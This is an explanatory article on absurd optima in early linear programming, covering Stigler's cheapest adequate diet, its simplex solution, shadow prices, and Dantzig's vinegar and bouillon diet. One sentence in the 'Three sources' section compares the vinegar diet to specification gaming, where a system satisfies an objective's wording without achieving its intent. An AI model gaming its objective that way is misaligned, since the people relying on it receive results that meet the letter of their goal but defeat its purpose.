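# Absurd optima in early linear programming: Stigler's diet problem and Dantzig's vinegar diet

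## What a linear program is and why its answers are extreme

In the early 1950s the American mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to choose a weight-loss diet for himself, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, as Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem*. He had written his diet as a linear program, a kind of problem for which he had devised the standard method of solution, and the vinegar was part of the correct solution to the program as written. An absurd optimum is an answer like this one, correct for the model but plainly unacceptable to the person who wrote the model.

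A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities to maximize or minimize a weighted sum, called the objective, subject to limits on other weighted sums, called constraints. In a diet problem, the quantities are amounts of food. The objective might be total cost, with prices as the weights, and a constraint might require at least 70 grams of protein a day. The answers that meet every constraint make up the feasible set, and a corner of that set is a vertex. An upper bound is a cap on the quantity of a single item, such as three cups of broth.

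A linear program assumes that each unit of a food adds the same amount to the objective and to every nutrient total, however much of that food the diet already contains and whatever else is in it. The two-hundredth bouillon cube adds as much as the first. However, *Optimized Diet*, a section of a textbook on linear programming, notes that the effects of nutrients depend on one another in non-linear ways, so no linear program captures a diet perfectly.

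The general diet problem has n foods and m nutrients. Write xⱼ for the quantity of food j, cⱼ for its cost per unit, aᵢⱼ for the amount of nutrient i in one unit of food j, and bᵢ for the daily requirement of nutrient i. The problem is to

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i = 1, …, m,

and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every food j.

Ferguson uses this problem in his lecture notes, *Linear Programming*, to illustrate what he calls the standard minimum problem. The last line is needed because without it a solution might include a negative amount of carrot to lower the total cost. None of the three lines accounts for taste or for how much a person can swallow.

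### Smith's broth and pecans

The "cost" in the objective need not be money. In *The Diet Problem Revisited* (1961), the economist Paul Smith argued that the dietary problem of sedentary Americans was excess weight rather than expense, and he replaced the prices used in earlier models with calories. His full model led to a diet of 349 calories a day. He introduced the model with a two-food example small enough to draw on paper.

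| | Calories | Protein | Vitamin B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef broth, one cup | 30 | 4 g | 0 |
| Pecans, ten nuts | 229 | 3 g | 0.1 mg |
| Daily requirement | none | 70 g | 1 mg |

Let x₁ be the number of cups of broth and x₂ the number of groups of ten pecans. The program minimizes 30x₁ + 229x₂ subject to 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 70 for protein and 0.1x₂ ≥ 1 for the vitamin, with neither quantity negative.

Only the pecans contain vitamin B1, so every permitted diet includes at least 100 of them. Those 100 pecans also provide 30 grams of protein, leaving 40 grams still needed. Broth has 7.5 calories per gram of protein and pecans have about 76, so the remaining protein comes from broth. The optimum is ten cups of beef broth and 100 pecans a day, which contain 300 + 2,290 = 2,590 calories.

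If we delete the vitamin constraint and change nothing else, the pecans drop out and the best diet becomes 17.5 cups of broth alone, at 525 calories. This is a large improvement by the only standard left in the model.

A person who doesn't want ten cups of broth might add an upper bound of five. The number of pecans then rises to about 167 to replace the lost protein, and the total rises to 3,967 calories.

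| Conditions in the model | Cups of broth | Pecans | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and vitamin B1 | 10 | 100 | 2,590 |
| Protein only | 17.5 | 0 | 525 |
| Protein, vitamin B1, at most 5 cups of broth | 5 | 167 | 3,967 |
| Protein, vitamin B1 and iron | 8.1 | 125 | 3,106 |

The last row needs explaining. Smith also gave an iron requirement of 10 milligrams, but he set it aside as redundant because he thought any diet with enough vitamin B1 would have enough iron. By his printed figures that is wrong, since ten pecans contain 0.8 milligrams of iron and 100 supply only 8. With iron in the model, the answer needs 125 pecans, and the vitamin requirement becomes redundant instead. Smith's published optimum of ten cups of broth and 100 pecans is therefore correct only for protein and vitamin B1. The error is easy to miss because the diet would look just as strange if it had enough iron.

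### Why some optimum is a corner

Smith's feasible set (iron aside), graphed with broth on one axis and pecans on the other, extends without limit upwards and to the right. Two straight edges bound it from below. One of its two vertices is the optimum, and the other is a diet of 233 pecans and no broth, with about 5,343 calories.

The optimum is one of these two points because, whenever an optimal diet exists, at least one is a vertex. Any permitted diet that is not a vertex lies on a straight line along which one can move a little way in both directions without breaking a constraint. The objective is a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate along the line. If it gets worse in one direction, it gets better in the other, and the diet was not optimal. If it stays level, one can move along the line without loss until reaching a new constraint, which must happen in at least one direction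 because no quantity can fall below zero. The diet at that point meets one more constraint exactly, with nothing to spare. (A constraint that an optimum meets exactly is called a binding constraint.) Repeating this step leads to a vertex with the same value as the original diet.

If a linear program with non-negative quantities has an optimum, some vertex is optimal. Ferguson states this result for bounded feasible sets, but a diet problem's feasible set is usually unbounded. The lecture notes *Basic solutions* give a short proof that assumes only that an optimum exists.

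A linear program can have other optima besides a vertex. Suppose ten pecans had 22.5 calories instead of 229. Either food would then provide a gram of protein for every 7.5 calories, and every mixture along the edge between the two vertices would be equally good. The recommended diet stays at ten cups of broth and 100 pecans as the calorie figure for ten pecans falls from 229 to 23, but one calorie lower, at 22, it becomes 233 pecans and no broth. A linear objective does not produce the gradual shift from one food to the other that a cook would make when adjusting a menu.

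The same reasoning limits the number of foods. Suppose a diet meets two nutrient requirements exactly and uses three foods. Holding both nutrient totals fixed imposes two equations on three changes in quantity, so some exchange among the foods leaves both totals unchanged. If the exchange lowers the cost in either direction, the diet was not the cheapest. If it doesn't change the cost, the exchange can continue until one food runs out, leaving two. With m nutrient constraints, some optimum therefore uses at most m foods. Smith's diet for protein and vitamin B1 has two foods, and the diet for protein alone has one. Requirements that the diet exceeds do not count towards m.

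The other foods are left out entirely, however reasonable they may be. Dantzig (1956), in *The Simplex Method*, built his procedure on the fact that setting all but the right m variables to zero gives an optimal solution. If the current set of variables is not the right one, the method exchanges it for a better one and tries again. Some procedure like this is necessary because there are so many possible sets. The first large test problem had 77 foods and nine requirements. Counting one extra variable for the overshoot on each requirement, there are about 460 billion ways to pick nine variables out of 86. At least 68 of the 77 foods had to be missing from the answer, whatever the prices. The economist George Stigler, who assembled that problem in 1945, before the simplex method existed, wrote that the list of eligible foods could shrink "at least to nine" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's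 *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem*, 2025).

Upper bounds on servings loosen the limit on the number of foods in the optimal diet, since each cap is a further constraint. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, works an example with corn at 18 cents a serving, milk at 23 cents and bread at 5 cents. The diet must supply between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and at least 5,000 units of vitamin A, and no food may exceed ten servings. The cheapest diet is ten servings of milk, ten of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15, so it contains three foods for two nutrients. Without the caps, ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread would meet the requirements for $2.91, 24 cents less. Corn enters only because bread has reached its cap.

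### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a constraint is how much the optimal value changes when the constraint changes by one small unit. Both shadow prices in Smith's example can be calculated by hand. One more gram of required protein requires another quarter cup of broth, which adds 7.5 calories. Another 0.1 milligram of required vitamin B1 requires ten more pecans, which add 229 calories. Those pecans also contain 3 grams of protein, which replaces 22.5 calories of broth, so the net increase is 206.5 calories, or 2,065 per milligram.

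Multiply each requirement by its shadow price and add: 70 × 7.5 + 1 × 2,065 = 525 + 2,065 = 2,590. This is the calorie total of the optimal diet, and the agreement proves that the diet is optimal. Any mixture of broth and pecans contains 4x₁ + 3x₂ grams of protein and 0.1x₂ milligrams of the vitamin. At the two shadow prices these are worth

7.5(4x₁ + 3x₂) + 2,065(0.1x₂) = 30x₁ + 229x₂,

which is exactly the number of calories in the mixture. A permitted diet has at least 70 grams of protein and at least 1 milligram of the vitamin, so it has at least 2,590 calories. However strange the diet looks, no better one exists within the model.

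Ferguson interprets the prices through a merchant who sells pure nutrients as pills. The merchant must set his prices so that the pills that match any food's nutrients cost no more than the food. The most he can charge for a full day's requirements equals the cost of the cheapest diet. This equality is the duality theorem of linear programming, and the merchant's best prices are the shadow prices. Smith, who minimized calories instead of dollars, called each nutrient's shadow price its "caloric price".

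Shadow prices show which conditions add most to the total being minimized. In Smith's diet, the requirement for one milligram of vitamin B1 accounts for four-fifths of the calories, and deleting it lowered the total by that whole amount, 2,065 calories. Caps have shadow prices too. In the NEOS Guide's example, allowing one more serving of bread would save about 11 cents, and one more of milk about 7. A requirement that the diet exceeds has a shadow price of zero, because changing it slightly doesn't affect the diet.

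All of these figures hold only within a range. Once the vitamin requirement passes 2⅓ milligrams, the pecans alone supply all the protein, the broth drops out, and each further milligram adds the full 2,290 calories. A more serious limitation for anyone diagnosing an odd answer is that shadow prices exist only for constraints that somebody wrote down. Dantzig's model had no limit on salt, so its solution could not include a shadow price for one.

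### Items without a cap

Minimizing calories or cost keeps quantities as low as the requirements allow, because every added unit of food makes the objective worse. Smith remarked that if he maximized calories instead, the problem would have no finite solution, since his feasible set has no upper limit on quantities. People who wished to gain weight could do so without limit unless the model included some constraint on capacity. Ferguson calls such a program unbounded.

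In a maximizing problem, a quantity stops growing only when it uses up some limit. Suppose the only limit is 1,500 calories a day. An item with 100 calories a unit can reach 15 units, an item listed at a tenth of a calorie can reach 15,000, and an item listed at zero calories can grow forever. Among the items with calories, the optimum uses the whole limit on whichever adds the most to the objective per calorie, and by the vertex argument one item is enough. An enormous but finite quantity in an answer therefore has a similar cause to an unbounded program, because each unit of the item uses very little of the limit.

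*A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (McCarl, 1998) says that a faulty formulation can be unbounded, be infeasible (no answer meets every constraint), or have an unrealistic optimum. The simplex method tests for the first two, and a solver can report either. The method has no test for an unrealistic optimum because such an optimum is algebraically the same as any other, so someone who knows something about food has to read the answer.

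### Three sources of an absurd optimum

Dantzig's slimming diet had one clear example of each of three faults. His objective was to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day.

Vinegar appeared in Dantzig's diet because of a wrong coefficient. He scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water, and his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with zero water content. A gallon of vinegar therefore counted as a gallon's weight of solid food. Finding such an error can take work, but correcting it only requires substituting the true number.

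After Dantzig struck vinegar from the list of foods, the computer's next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because the model had no constraint on salt. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no maximum, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to take too much. Conversable Economist concludes that the conditions people leave out are often the ones too obvious to state. The same fault appears in a textbook exercise. In *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant must add vitamins A and C and fibre to its dishes as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and a cellar stock of pickled cucumbers that probably can't be sold and are priced at almost nothing. The optimal solution serves 290 grams of pickled cucumber with every dish, and *Optimized Diet* suggests capping the amount.

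Dantzig wanted a diet that would make him feel full, but he optimized dry weight, a proxy he could measure. Perfect data and a full list of health limits would not have fixed this problem. No table gives the fullness per gram of 500 foods, and fullness probably does not add up across foods as a linear objective requires. Dry weight may be a fair guide for comparing two ordinary dinners. But the optimum of a linear program is at a corner of the feasible set, often far from any ordinary dinner, and we can't infer much from experience with ordinary dinners about how well the guide works there.

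The three faults are easy to confuse in practice, because an upper bound on the excessive item hides the problem whichever fault caused it. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, but his model still had no limit on salt from other sources.

Artificial intelligence researchers use a related term, specification gaming, for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). The vinegar diet fits the wording of this definition, although a linear program does not learn and its solver only applies a fixed procedure to the numbers supplied.

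## Stigler's cheapest adequate diet and its exact solution, 1945 to 1947

Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, set out to find how little an adequate diet could cost. Nutritionists had already recommended "low-cost", "moderate" and "expensive" diets to the American public, but as far as Stigler knew, nobody had calculated the minimum cost of the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins that these nutritionists considered adequate. The figure interested him in itself, and he also wanted it to show what "low-cost" meant.

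Stigler's consumer was a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds, whom he took to be an economist. The nine requirements came from the daily allowances that the US National Research Council had issued in 1943. Stigler listed 77 foods with their retail prices in August 1939 and calculated how much of each nutrient a dollar would buy. A dollar bought nearly 28 pounds of wheat flour, which had 44,700 calories but no vitamin A, or about 12 pounds of spinach, which had only 1,100 calories but 918,400 units of vitamin A. With the data in this form, the unknowns are the dollars spent on each food in a year, and the objective is to minimize their sum.

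### Narrowing down 77 foods

Stigler could discard most of the foods without any search. A dollar's worth of sugar contained 34,900 calories and none of the other eight nutrients. A dollar's worth of flour contained more calories, along with protein, iron and B vitamins, so replacing sugar with flour always made a diet cheaper. Evaporated milk had more of all nine nutrients per dollar than strawberry preserves. Such comparisons removed 62 foods and left 15.

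He could then compare single foods with mixtures. Flour alone can't replace cornmeal, because cornmeal has some vitamin A and flour has none. But 96 cents' worth of flour and 4 cents' worth of spinach together contain at least as much of every nutrient as a dollar's worth of cornmeal, so cornmeal can't be part of a cheapest diet at those prices. For instance, the mixture has about 43,000 calories, compared with 36,000 in the cornmeal, and 36,700 units of vitamin A, compared with 30,900.

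This shortens the list but does not settle how much of each remaining food to buy. Stigler wrote that "there does not appear to be any direct method" of minimizing a linear function under linear conditions, and he found his quantities by trial and error. He did not claim to have reached the minimum, but he gave reasons for thinking that the cost could not fall much further.

### The diets of 1939 and 1944

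Stigler worked out one diet for August 1939 prices and another for August 1944 prices, each with quantities for a whole year.

| Food | 1939 quantity | 1944 quantity | 1939 cost | 1944 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | 535 lb | $13.33 | $34.53 |
| Pancake flour | none | 134 lb | | $13.08 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | none | $16.80 | |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | 107 lb | $4.11 | $5.23 |
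| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | none | $3.84 | |
| Spinach | 23 lb | 13 lb | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Pork liver | none | 25 lb | | $5.48 |
| Total | | | $39.93 | $59.88 |

The 1939 diet cost about 11 cents a day. Dantzig took a job as a government statistical clerk in 1937 at $1,440 a year, and ten days of that salary would have paid for a year of the diet.

The cost of the diet rose by half between 1939 and 1944, and its contents changed more than a shopper's habits would. Beans were the largest expense in the 1939 diet, which included more than three-quarters of a pound of them a day, but the 1944 diet contained no beans.

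Accounts of the 1944 diet disagree. Collins, in *The Stigler diet*, dates it to 1945 and puts the two kinds of flour together at over 700 pounds. The blog post *The Stigler diet is still as cheap as can be* gives daily amounts of flour that come to about 730 pounds a year, whereas the quantities in the table add up to 669. The smaller figure is more plausible. At roughly 1,600 calories a pound, 669 pounds of flour a year supplies about 2,930 calories a day, and the liver and vegetables supply the 70 or so needed to reach 3,000. The blog post's two pounds a day would supply 3,200 calories from flour alone, an odd surplus in a least-cost diet made almost wholly of flour. Some later tables also list beef liver in the 1944 diet, but it belongs to the exact solution for 1939.

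Smith reported that Stigler later put the cost at $8 a month in 1945 prices, or $96 a year. That is 60 per cent more than his figure for the year before. Food prices did not rise that much, so he presumably used different assumptions.

The nutrient content of the 1939 diet follows from Stigler's figures per dollar.

| Nutrient | Daily requirement | In the 1939 diet |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 3,000 | 2,994 |
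| Protein | 70 g | 136 g |
| Calcium | 0.8 g | 0.8 g |
| Iron | 12 mg | 51 mg |
| Vitamin A | 5,000 units | 5,010 units |
| Thiamine (vitamin B1) | 1.8 mg | 4.0 mg |
| Riboflavin (vitamin B2) | 2.7 mg | 2.7 mg |
| Niacin | 18 mg | 27 mg |
| Vitamin C | 75 mg | 75 mg |

The six missing calories are probably due to rounding. The diet almost exactly meets the requirements for calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C, but it has about twice the required protein and four times the required iron. Collins argues that the diet would leave a person permanently hungry because less than a tenth of it is protein. That proportion matches the requirement, in which 70 grams of protein provide 280 of 3,000 calories, but the requirement is only a minimum. The flour and beans bring the actual figure to about 18 per cent.

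### Which apple?

Stigler explained at length how weak his data were. Dantzig suspected that Stigler was protecting himself, because he had a reputation for harshly criticizing other economists' research and now had to offer something constructive of his own. But the difficulties were real. Nutrient tables had an entry for apples, but Stigler questioned which apples it referred to, since their vitamin C varied from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 grams depending on the variety. It also mattered whether the apple was fresh or had been in a barrel for six months, and whether it was eaten raw or in a pie.

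Other work from the period supports Stigler. *Factors Influencing Ascorbic Acid Retention in Apple Juice* describes a 1934 test of 21 apple varieties grown in Massachusetts, which measured how much of each a guinea pig had to eat daily to avoid vitamin C deficiency. Four grams of Baldwin were enough, but it took more than 25 grams of McIntosh. Briggs (1945), in *The effect of storage on the qualities and ascorbic acid content*, found that McIntosh apples grown in Montana averaged 2.08 milligrams of ascorbic acid per 100 grams, close to the bottom of Stigler's range, and lost a significant amount of it over four months in cold storage.

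The diet contains no apples, but an error of this size in one of its foods would do more harm than in ordinary meals. A person who eats thirty foods gets a little vitamin C from many of them, and mistakes in the table partly cancel out. In the 1939 diet, cabbage supplies about four-fifths of the vitamin C and spinach over nine-tenths of the vitamin A. If the cabbage lost half its vitamin C in cooking, the daily intake would fall from 75 milligrams to about 45. The diet includes exactly as much cabbage as the table requires, so it has no margin for this loss.

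### The argument with the dietitians

Stigler deliberately left taste out. "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," he wrote, and he thought it would be absurd to economize so severely on food to have more of other things. He wanted a cost figure to compare with the official diets. Hazel Stiebeling, a nutritionist at the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Home Economics, had published food plans in the 1930s at several levels of cost, including one she intended to be adequate at minimum cost. By Dantzig's account, the official low-cost diets cost twice as much as Stigler's.

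Stigler attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of particular foods. He did not deny that people want these things, but he objected that the dietitians had decided for themselves how much variety a poor family ought to have, added its cost to the cost of the vitamins, and published the sum as though all of it had a scientific basis. He argued that nobody could state the cultural requirements of people in general, and that dietitians who kept publishing minimum diets should at least report the physical and cultural parts separately.

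The distinction matters to anyone who uses such a budget to set a relief payment. Suppose the official diet costs $80 a year and bare nutrition costs $40. An official who wants to cut the payment to $70 should know whether the family will lose vitamins or variety, and he cannot learn that from the $80 figure alone.

Stiebeling's side of the argument is stronger than it appears in Stigler's paper. She was writing plans for families to cook and eat, and a plan that costs half as much saves them no money if they abandon it after a week. In that sense, some allowance for custom is part of the physical requirement, because people only get nutrients from food they actually eat.

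Variety also mattered for nutrition. Wilbur Atwater, who had analysed American foods for the Department of Agriculture at the end of the nineteenth century, judged foods by what their protein and energy cost. He considered fresh fruit, watery vegetables and eggs extravagant and saw no reason why a person could not stay healthy on the cheapest dried foods. Vitamins were then unknown. If Stigler's model required only calories and protein, the cheapest diet would be wheat flour alone, 680 pounds a year for $24.50. It has no vitamin A or C, and a person who lived on it would eventually get scurvy.

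Stigler's nine requirements would have prevented that, but his list was also incomplete. By the 1970s the official allowances also covered phosphorus, magnesium, zinc, folacin and vitamins B6, B12 and E. Chemists isolated vitamin B12 only in 1948, three years after Stigler's paper. Plants contain practically none of it, and the only animal food in the 1939 diet is a little over two ounces of evaporated milk a day. A nutritionist who insisted on some meat, eggs and fresh fruit for the sake of custom was also protecting her families from deficiencies in nutrients that nobody had yet thought to list. Minimizing cost removes that protection, because it cuts every food back to what is needed to supply the listed nutrients.

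Stigler's demand for two figures is still reasonable despite this objection. A planner can calculate the cheapest diet with rules about taste and the cheapest diet without them, and publish both. Later researchers measured this difference in cost, now known as the Stigler gap. But Stigler was not quite right to treat $39.93 as the physical part of the budget, because it was the cost of just nine nutrients. The dispute over official diets outlasted both his figures and Stiebeling's. Foytik (1974), in *The Economy Diet*, still complained that low-cost food plans gave little guidance to people with limited food budgets and argued that much cheaper diets were possible.

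### Cornfield's problem and the home economist

Dantzig encountered the dietitians' resentment in 1947, before he had read Stigler's paper. He was trying to mechanize planning for the US air force, and started from the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which describes how each industry uses the products of the others. Dantzig generalized it to cover change over time and alternative ways of doing the same thing, and added an objective. This gave him the linear programming model, but he had no way to solve it. He looked for an existing method and consulted the economist Tjalling Koopmans and the mathematician John von Neumann, but found none. So he invented the simplex method and looked for a problem to test it on.

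Marvin Hoffenberg, a member of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' input-output team, suggested a diet problem during an informal meeting at the Pentagon. His colleague Jerome Cornfield had worked on it some years earlier for the Army, which wanted a low-cost diet that met a soldier's nutritional needs. Cornfield was therefore working on the same question as Stigler at about the same time.

Cornfield couldn't find his data, so Dantzig had to rebuild the problem from the beginning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could give him food prices, and a National Research Council brochure listed the nutritional requirements. For the nutrient content of foods, he went to the Bureau of Home Economics and spoke to a home economist he described as a well-known authority on nutrition. She was warm and helpful until she understood what he wanted. She then recited several references, including Stigler's article,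 so quickly that he had to ask her to repeat them, which she did before sending him away.

Dantzig read the article and concluded that a footnote at the end had infuriated her. In his paraphrase, it accused tax-supported bureaucrats of recommending low-cost diets at twice the price "for reasons best known to themselves". This is a poor summary of Stigler, who had given the dietitians' reasons and objected to how they presented them, but it probably conveys how the argument sounded in the office that produced the official diets. The article impressed Dantzig, who later devoted a chapter of his textbook to it.

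The test that followed used Stigler's data, so the subject was the economist of 154 pounds rather than the soldier.

### From one vertex to a better one

A vertex of Stigler's problem has at most nine non-zero quantities, counting both foods and surpluses over the requirements. The simplex method starts at a vertex and tests the edges that meet there. To move along an edge, it increases one food or surplus from zero and adjusts the other quantities so that every requirement still holds. If this lowers the cost, the method continues along the edge until another quantity reaches zero. That point is the next vertex, where the method repeats the process. It stops when no edge lowers the cost. The feasible set of a linear program has flat sides and no dents, so a vertex that is at least as cheap as all its neighbours is at least as cheap as every other feasible point.

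In *Origins of the Simplex Method*, Dantzig recalled that his first idea, in the summer of 1947, was to step along the edges of the feasible set, and that he rejected it at once. He wrote that any trained mathematician would have thought of it, and that it had to be inefficient because it wandered along the outside of the set until it happened on the optimum. His intuition was reasonable, given the billions of candidate vertices, but each step that lowers the cost rules out a return to any earlier vertex, and in practice the method usually needs only a few steps per constraint.

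Six of Stigler's foods are enough to show how it works. The table shows how much of five nutrients a dollar's worth of each food contained. The 1939 diet supplied no surplus of these nutrients, except for slightly more riboflavin than required.

| One dollar's worth | Calories | Calcium | Vitamin A | Riboflavin | Vitamin C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 44,700 | 2.0 g | 0 | 33.3 mg | 0 |
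| Dried navy beans | 26,900 | 11.4 g | 0 | 24.6 mg | 0 |
| Evaporated milk | 8,400 | 15.1 g | 26,000 units | 23.5 mg | 60 mg |
| Beef liver | 2,200 | 0.2 g | 169,200 units | 50.8 mg | 525 mg |
| Cabbage | 2,600 | 4.0 g | 7,200 units | 4.5 mg | 5,369 mg |
| Spinach | 1,100 | 0 | 918,400 units | 13.8 mg | 2,755 mg |
| Requirement for a year | 1,095,000 | 292 g | 1,825,000 units | 985.5 mg | 27,375 mg |

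Stigler's diet is a convenient, though not a necessary, starting point for the simplex method because it is very nearly a vertex. It contains five foods, and its surplus of riboflavin is only about half a per cent. Removing the surplus means buying about ten fewer cans of milk and eleven pounds less flour, with sixteen pounds more beans to keep up the calcium and calories. The new diet is a vertex and costs $39.80.

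This diet does not contain beef liver. If we add ten cents' worth and keep all five nutrients exactly at their requirements, the liver provides so much riboflavin that we can drop 45 cents' worth of milk and 31 cents' worth of flour. We then need 66 cents' worth of extra beans, mainly to replace the calcium in the milk. With tiny reductions in cabbage and spinach, the exchange saves 2 cents. Because costs and nutrients scale linearly, each further ten cents' worth of liver also saves 2 cents, until no milk is left at 2.6 pounds of liver a year.

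| | Stigler's diet | After removing the surplus | After adding liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | 359 lb | 299 lb |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | 301 lb | 378 lb |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | 47 cans | none |
| Beef liver | none | none | 2.6 lb |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | 111 lb | 111 lb |
| Spinach | 23 lb | 23 lb | 23 lb |
| Cost for a year | $39.93 | $39.80 | $39.66 |

No further exchange lowers the cost, because at the shadow prices a dollar's worth of any excluded food contains less than a dollar's worth of nutrients. Evaporated milk comes closest of the foods discussed here, at 96 cents. Potatoes provide about 66 cents' worth and cornmeal about 51.

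### Nine clerks and 24 cents

In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman, of the Mathematical Tables Project at the National Bureau of Standards, organized the hand calculation. Each food had its own column of figures, and Laderman gave each of nine clerks eight or nine of the 77 columns. They used hand-operated desk calculators and wrote out every round of the method on separate worksheets. Dantzig put the total effort at about 120 man-days, or some 13 working days for each clerk. Laderman afterwards joined the worksheets into one huge page, which the group called the Table Cloth. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author on game theory, wrote from Princeton that he would like to come and see the page, which later disappeared.

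The clerks' answer cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's. Its five foods were wheat flour, dried navy beans, cabbage, spinach and beef liver. Recalculating from Stigler's printed figures gives $39.66, and the three-cent difference is probably due to rounding in the clerks' hand calculation.

Smith gave a different list for the diet found by the simplex method: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach, navy beans, cornmeal, peanut butter, lard, potatoes and beef liver. This list has ten foods, although Smith had correctly said that nine constraints allow at most nine. The simplex method stops only at vertices, so it can't have produced this diet. Smith may have copied a list of candidate foods by mistake. All ten are among the candidates in *Stigler's Nutrition Model*, a small version of the problem that comes with the GAMS modelling program and follows Dantzig's textbook.

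Beef liver, the only animal food in the optimal diet, is there to supply the last 0.09 milligrams of the daily riboflavin requirement, which takes less than an ounce a week. Flour, beans, cabbage and spinach already supply 2.61 milligrams a day without any liver. At the shadow prices, the riboflavin requirement accounts for $16.12 of the $39.66, more than any other nutrient, but deleting it would save only 53 cents because its shadow price applies only to those last 0.09 milligrams. If the requirement is below 2.61 milligrams, the shadow price of riboflavin is zero, and calories and calcium account for most of the cost instead. By the 1970s the official riboflavin allowance for a man had fallen from 2.7 milligrams to 1.6. That change alone would remove the liver from the optimal diet in Stigler's model.

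The computation was a successful test of the simplex method. It also confirmed Stigler's belief that his cost was close to the minimum, which he had missed by about 0.6 per cent. The exact solution was slightly worse to eat than the approximate one. It replaced the milk with a small amount of liver and raised the dried beans from 285 pounds a year to 378, more than a pound a day. A better method of solution could improve only the cost, because the model was set up to minimize cost alone.

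## Dantzig's own diet in the early 1950s: vinegar, bouillon, bran and molasses

In 1952 Dantzig left the Pentagon for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. When his doctor advised him to lose weight, he decided to write his diet as a linear program and use a computer to choose his meals. He intended to eat the resulting diet, whereas Stigler had not expected anyone to eat his, and the clerks who improved on it were only testing a method.

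Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician known for his work on network flows, asked him if he was crazy. As Dantzig remembered it, Fulkerson objected that they solved models to get schedules for other people to follow, not for themselves.

### Scoring fullness

Dantzig made three changes to Stigler's model. He used more than 500 foods instead of 77, because he wanted more variety. He limited the diet to less than 1,500 calories a day, whereas Stigler had required at least 3,000. He was not trying to save money, so instead of minimizing cost he maximized the feeling of being full, because he thought the trouble with a diet was that one is always hungry.

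After much thought he chose dry weight as the measure. Write wⱼ for the weight of one unit of food j, hⱼ for the weight of the water in it and kⱼ for its calories. The program was to

maximize (w₁ − h₁)x₁ + (w₂ − h₂)x₂ + … + (wₙ − hₙ)xₙ

subject to k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ ≤ 1,500,

with the usual minimum for each nutrient and no negative quantities. Dantzig's article does not list the nutrients he included, or any of his data.

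Dantzig was sensible to subtract the water. If the whole weight of a food counted, plain tea would add to fullness without adding calories, and the program would be unbounded. But water is also much of what makes vegetables filling. Chest of Books' *Average Composition Of American Food Products*, an old table of foods as purchased, gives 240 calories a pound for parsnips and 1,655 for dried peas. For 1,500 calories, a person could have a little over six pounds of parsnips or about 14½ ounces of peas. The parsnips contain roughly 386 grams of dry matter and the peas 372, so the two are almost equally filling by Dantzig's measure. Boiling the peas would add water and make them bulkier, but it wouldn't raise their score.

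Dantzig's diet is unlikely to date from much before 1954, because he used an IBM 701. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) describes an earlier RAND program that ran on a card-fed calculator and could take about 45 constraints and 70 variables, too few for Dantzig's 500 foods. In 1953 it solved a version of Stigler's problem in about eight hours, a good part of which went on feeding in cards by hand. The version for the 701 followed in 1954–55. Orchard-Hays's *Background, Development, and Extensions of the Revised Simplex Method* (1954) already discussed RAND's codes for that machine, and INFORMS, the American operations research society, also gives a date of about 1954.

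### Four runs

One day Dantzig told his wife, Anne, to feed him whatever diet the 701 computed, starting with supper that evening. At about five o'clock she telephoned to ask what she should cook. He read out the amounts, and she thought the diet a bit weird but conceivable. She laughed when he added the 500 gallons of vinegar.

The cause was that Dantzig's data listed vinegar as containing no water. Vinegar is about 95 per cent water, so 100 grams of it should have scored about 5 but scored 100. It was therefore the only food scored by its full weight, a method Dantzig had rejected for all foods.

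Dantzig did not say which table he used. The standard federal one was Watt and Merrill's *Composition of foods* (1950), from the Department of Agriculture's home economics bureau. If he used it, his data came from the bureau that had turned him away in 1947.

Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and took it off the list instead of correcting its water content. The correction would probably have had the same effect, because vinegar with its true water content scores no better per calorie than dried peas. But removing vinegar didn't fix any other wrong water figures among the 500 foods, and a smaller error might have produced a portion plausible enough that nobody questioned it.

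The next day Dantzig called Anne so she could prepare supper. The menu again seemed plausible, except for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Anne asked if he was trying to corner the bullion market. The following morning he tested how many cubes he could manage at breakfast. He started with four Bovril cubes in a cup of hot water and spat it out because it tasted like brine. After asking his doctor about salt, he set an upper bound of three cubes a day.

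The model's lack of a maximum for salt only partly explains the bouillon. Salt has weight but no water, so it raised Dantzig's objective, and it has no calories, so the calorie limit did not restrict it. A bouillon cube is more than half salt. If plain table salt had been one of the 500 foods, the program would have been unbounded. With a better measure of fullness, bouillon would have scored poorly, and Dantzig might never have noticed that the salt limit was missing.

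On the third day, Dantzig's diet included two pounds of bran. Anne said she doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much. She offered to buy finely milled bran and limit him to a couple of cupfuls a day, and he added a corresponding upper bound to the model.

Bran is the only one of the four items for which the objective was partly right. It is dry and fibrous, has few calories for its weight, and is filling, so a dietitian might well have suggested some. The mistake was to assume that the second pound adds as much fullness as the first and is no harder to eat. Neither corrected data nor the salt limit would have fixed this.

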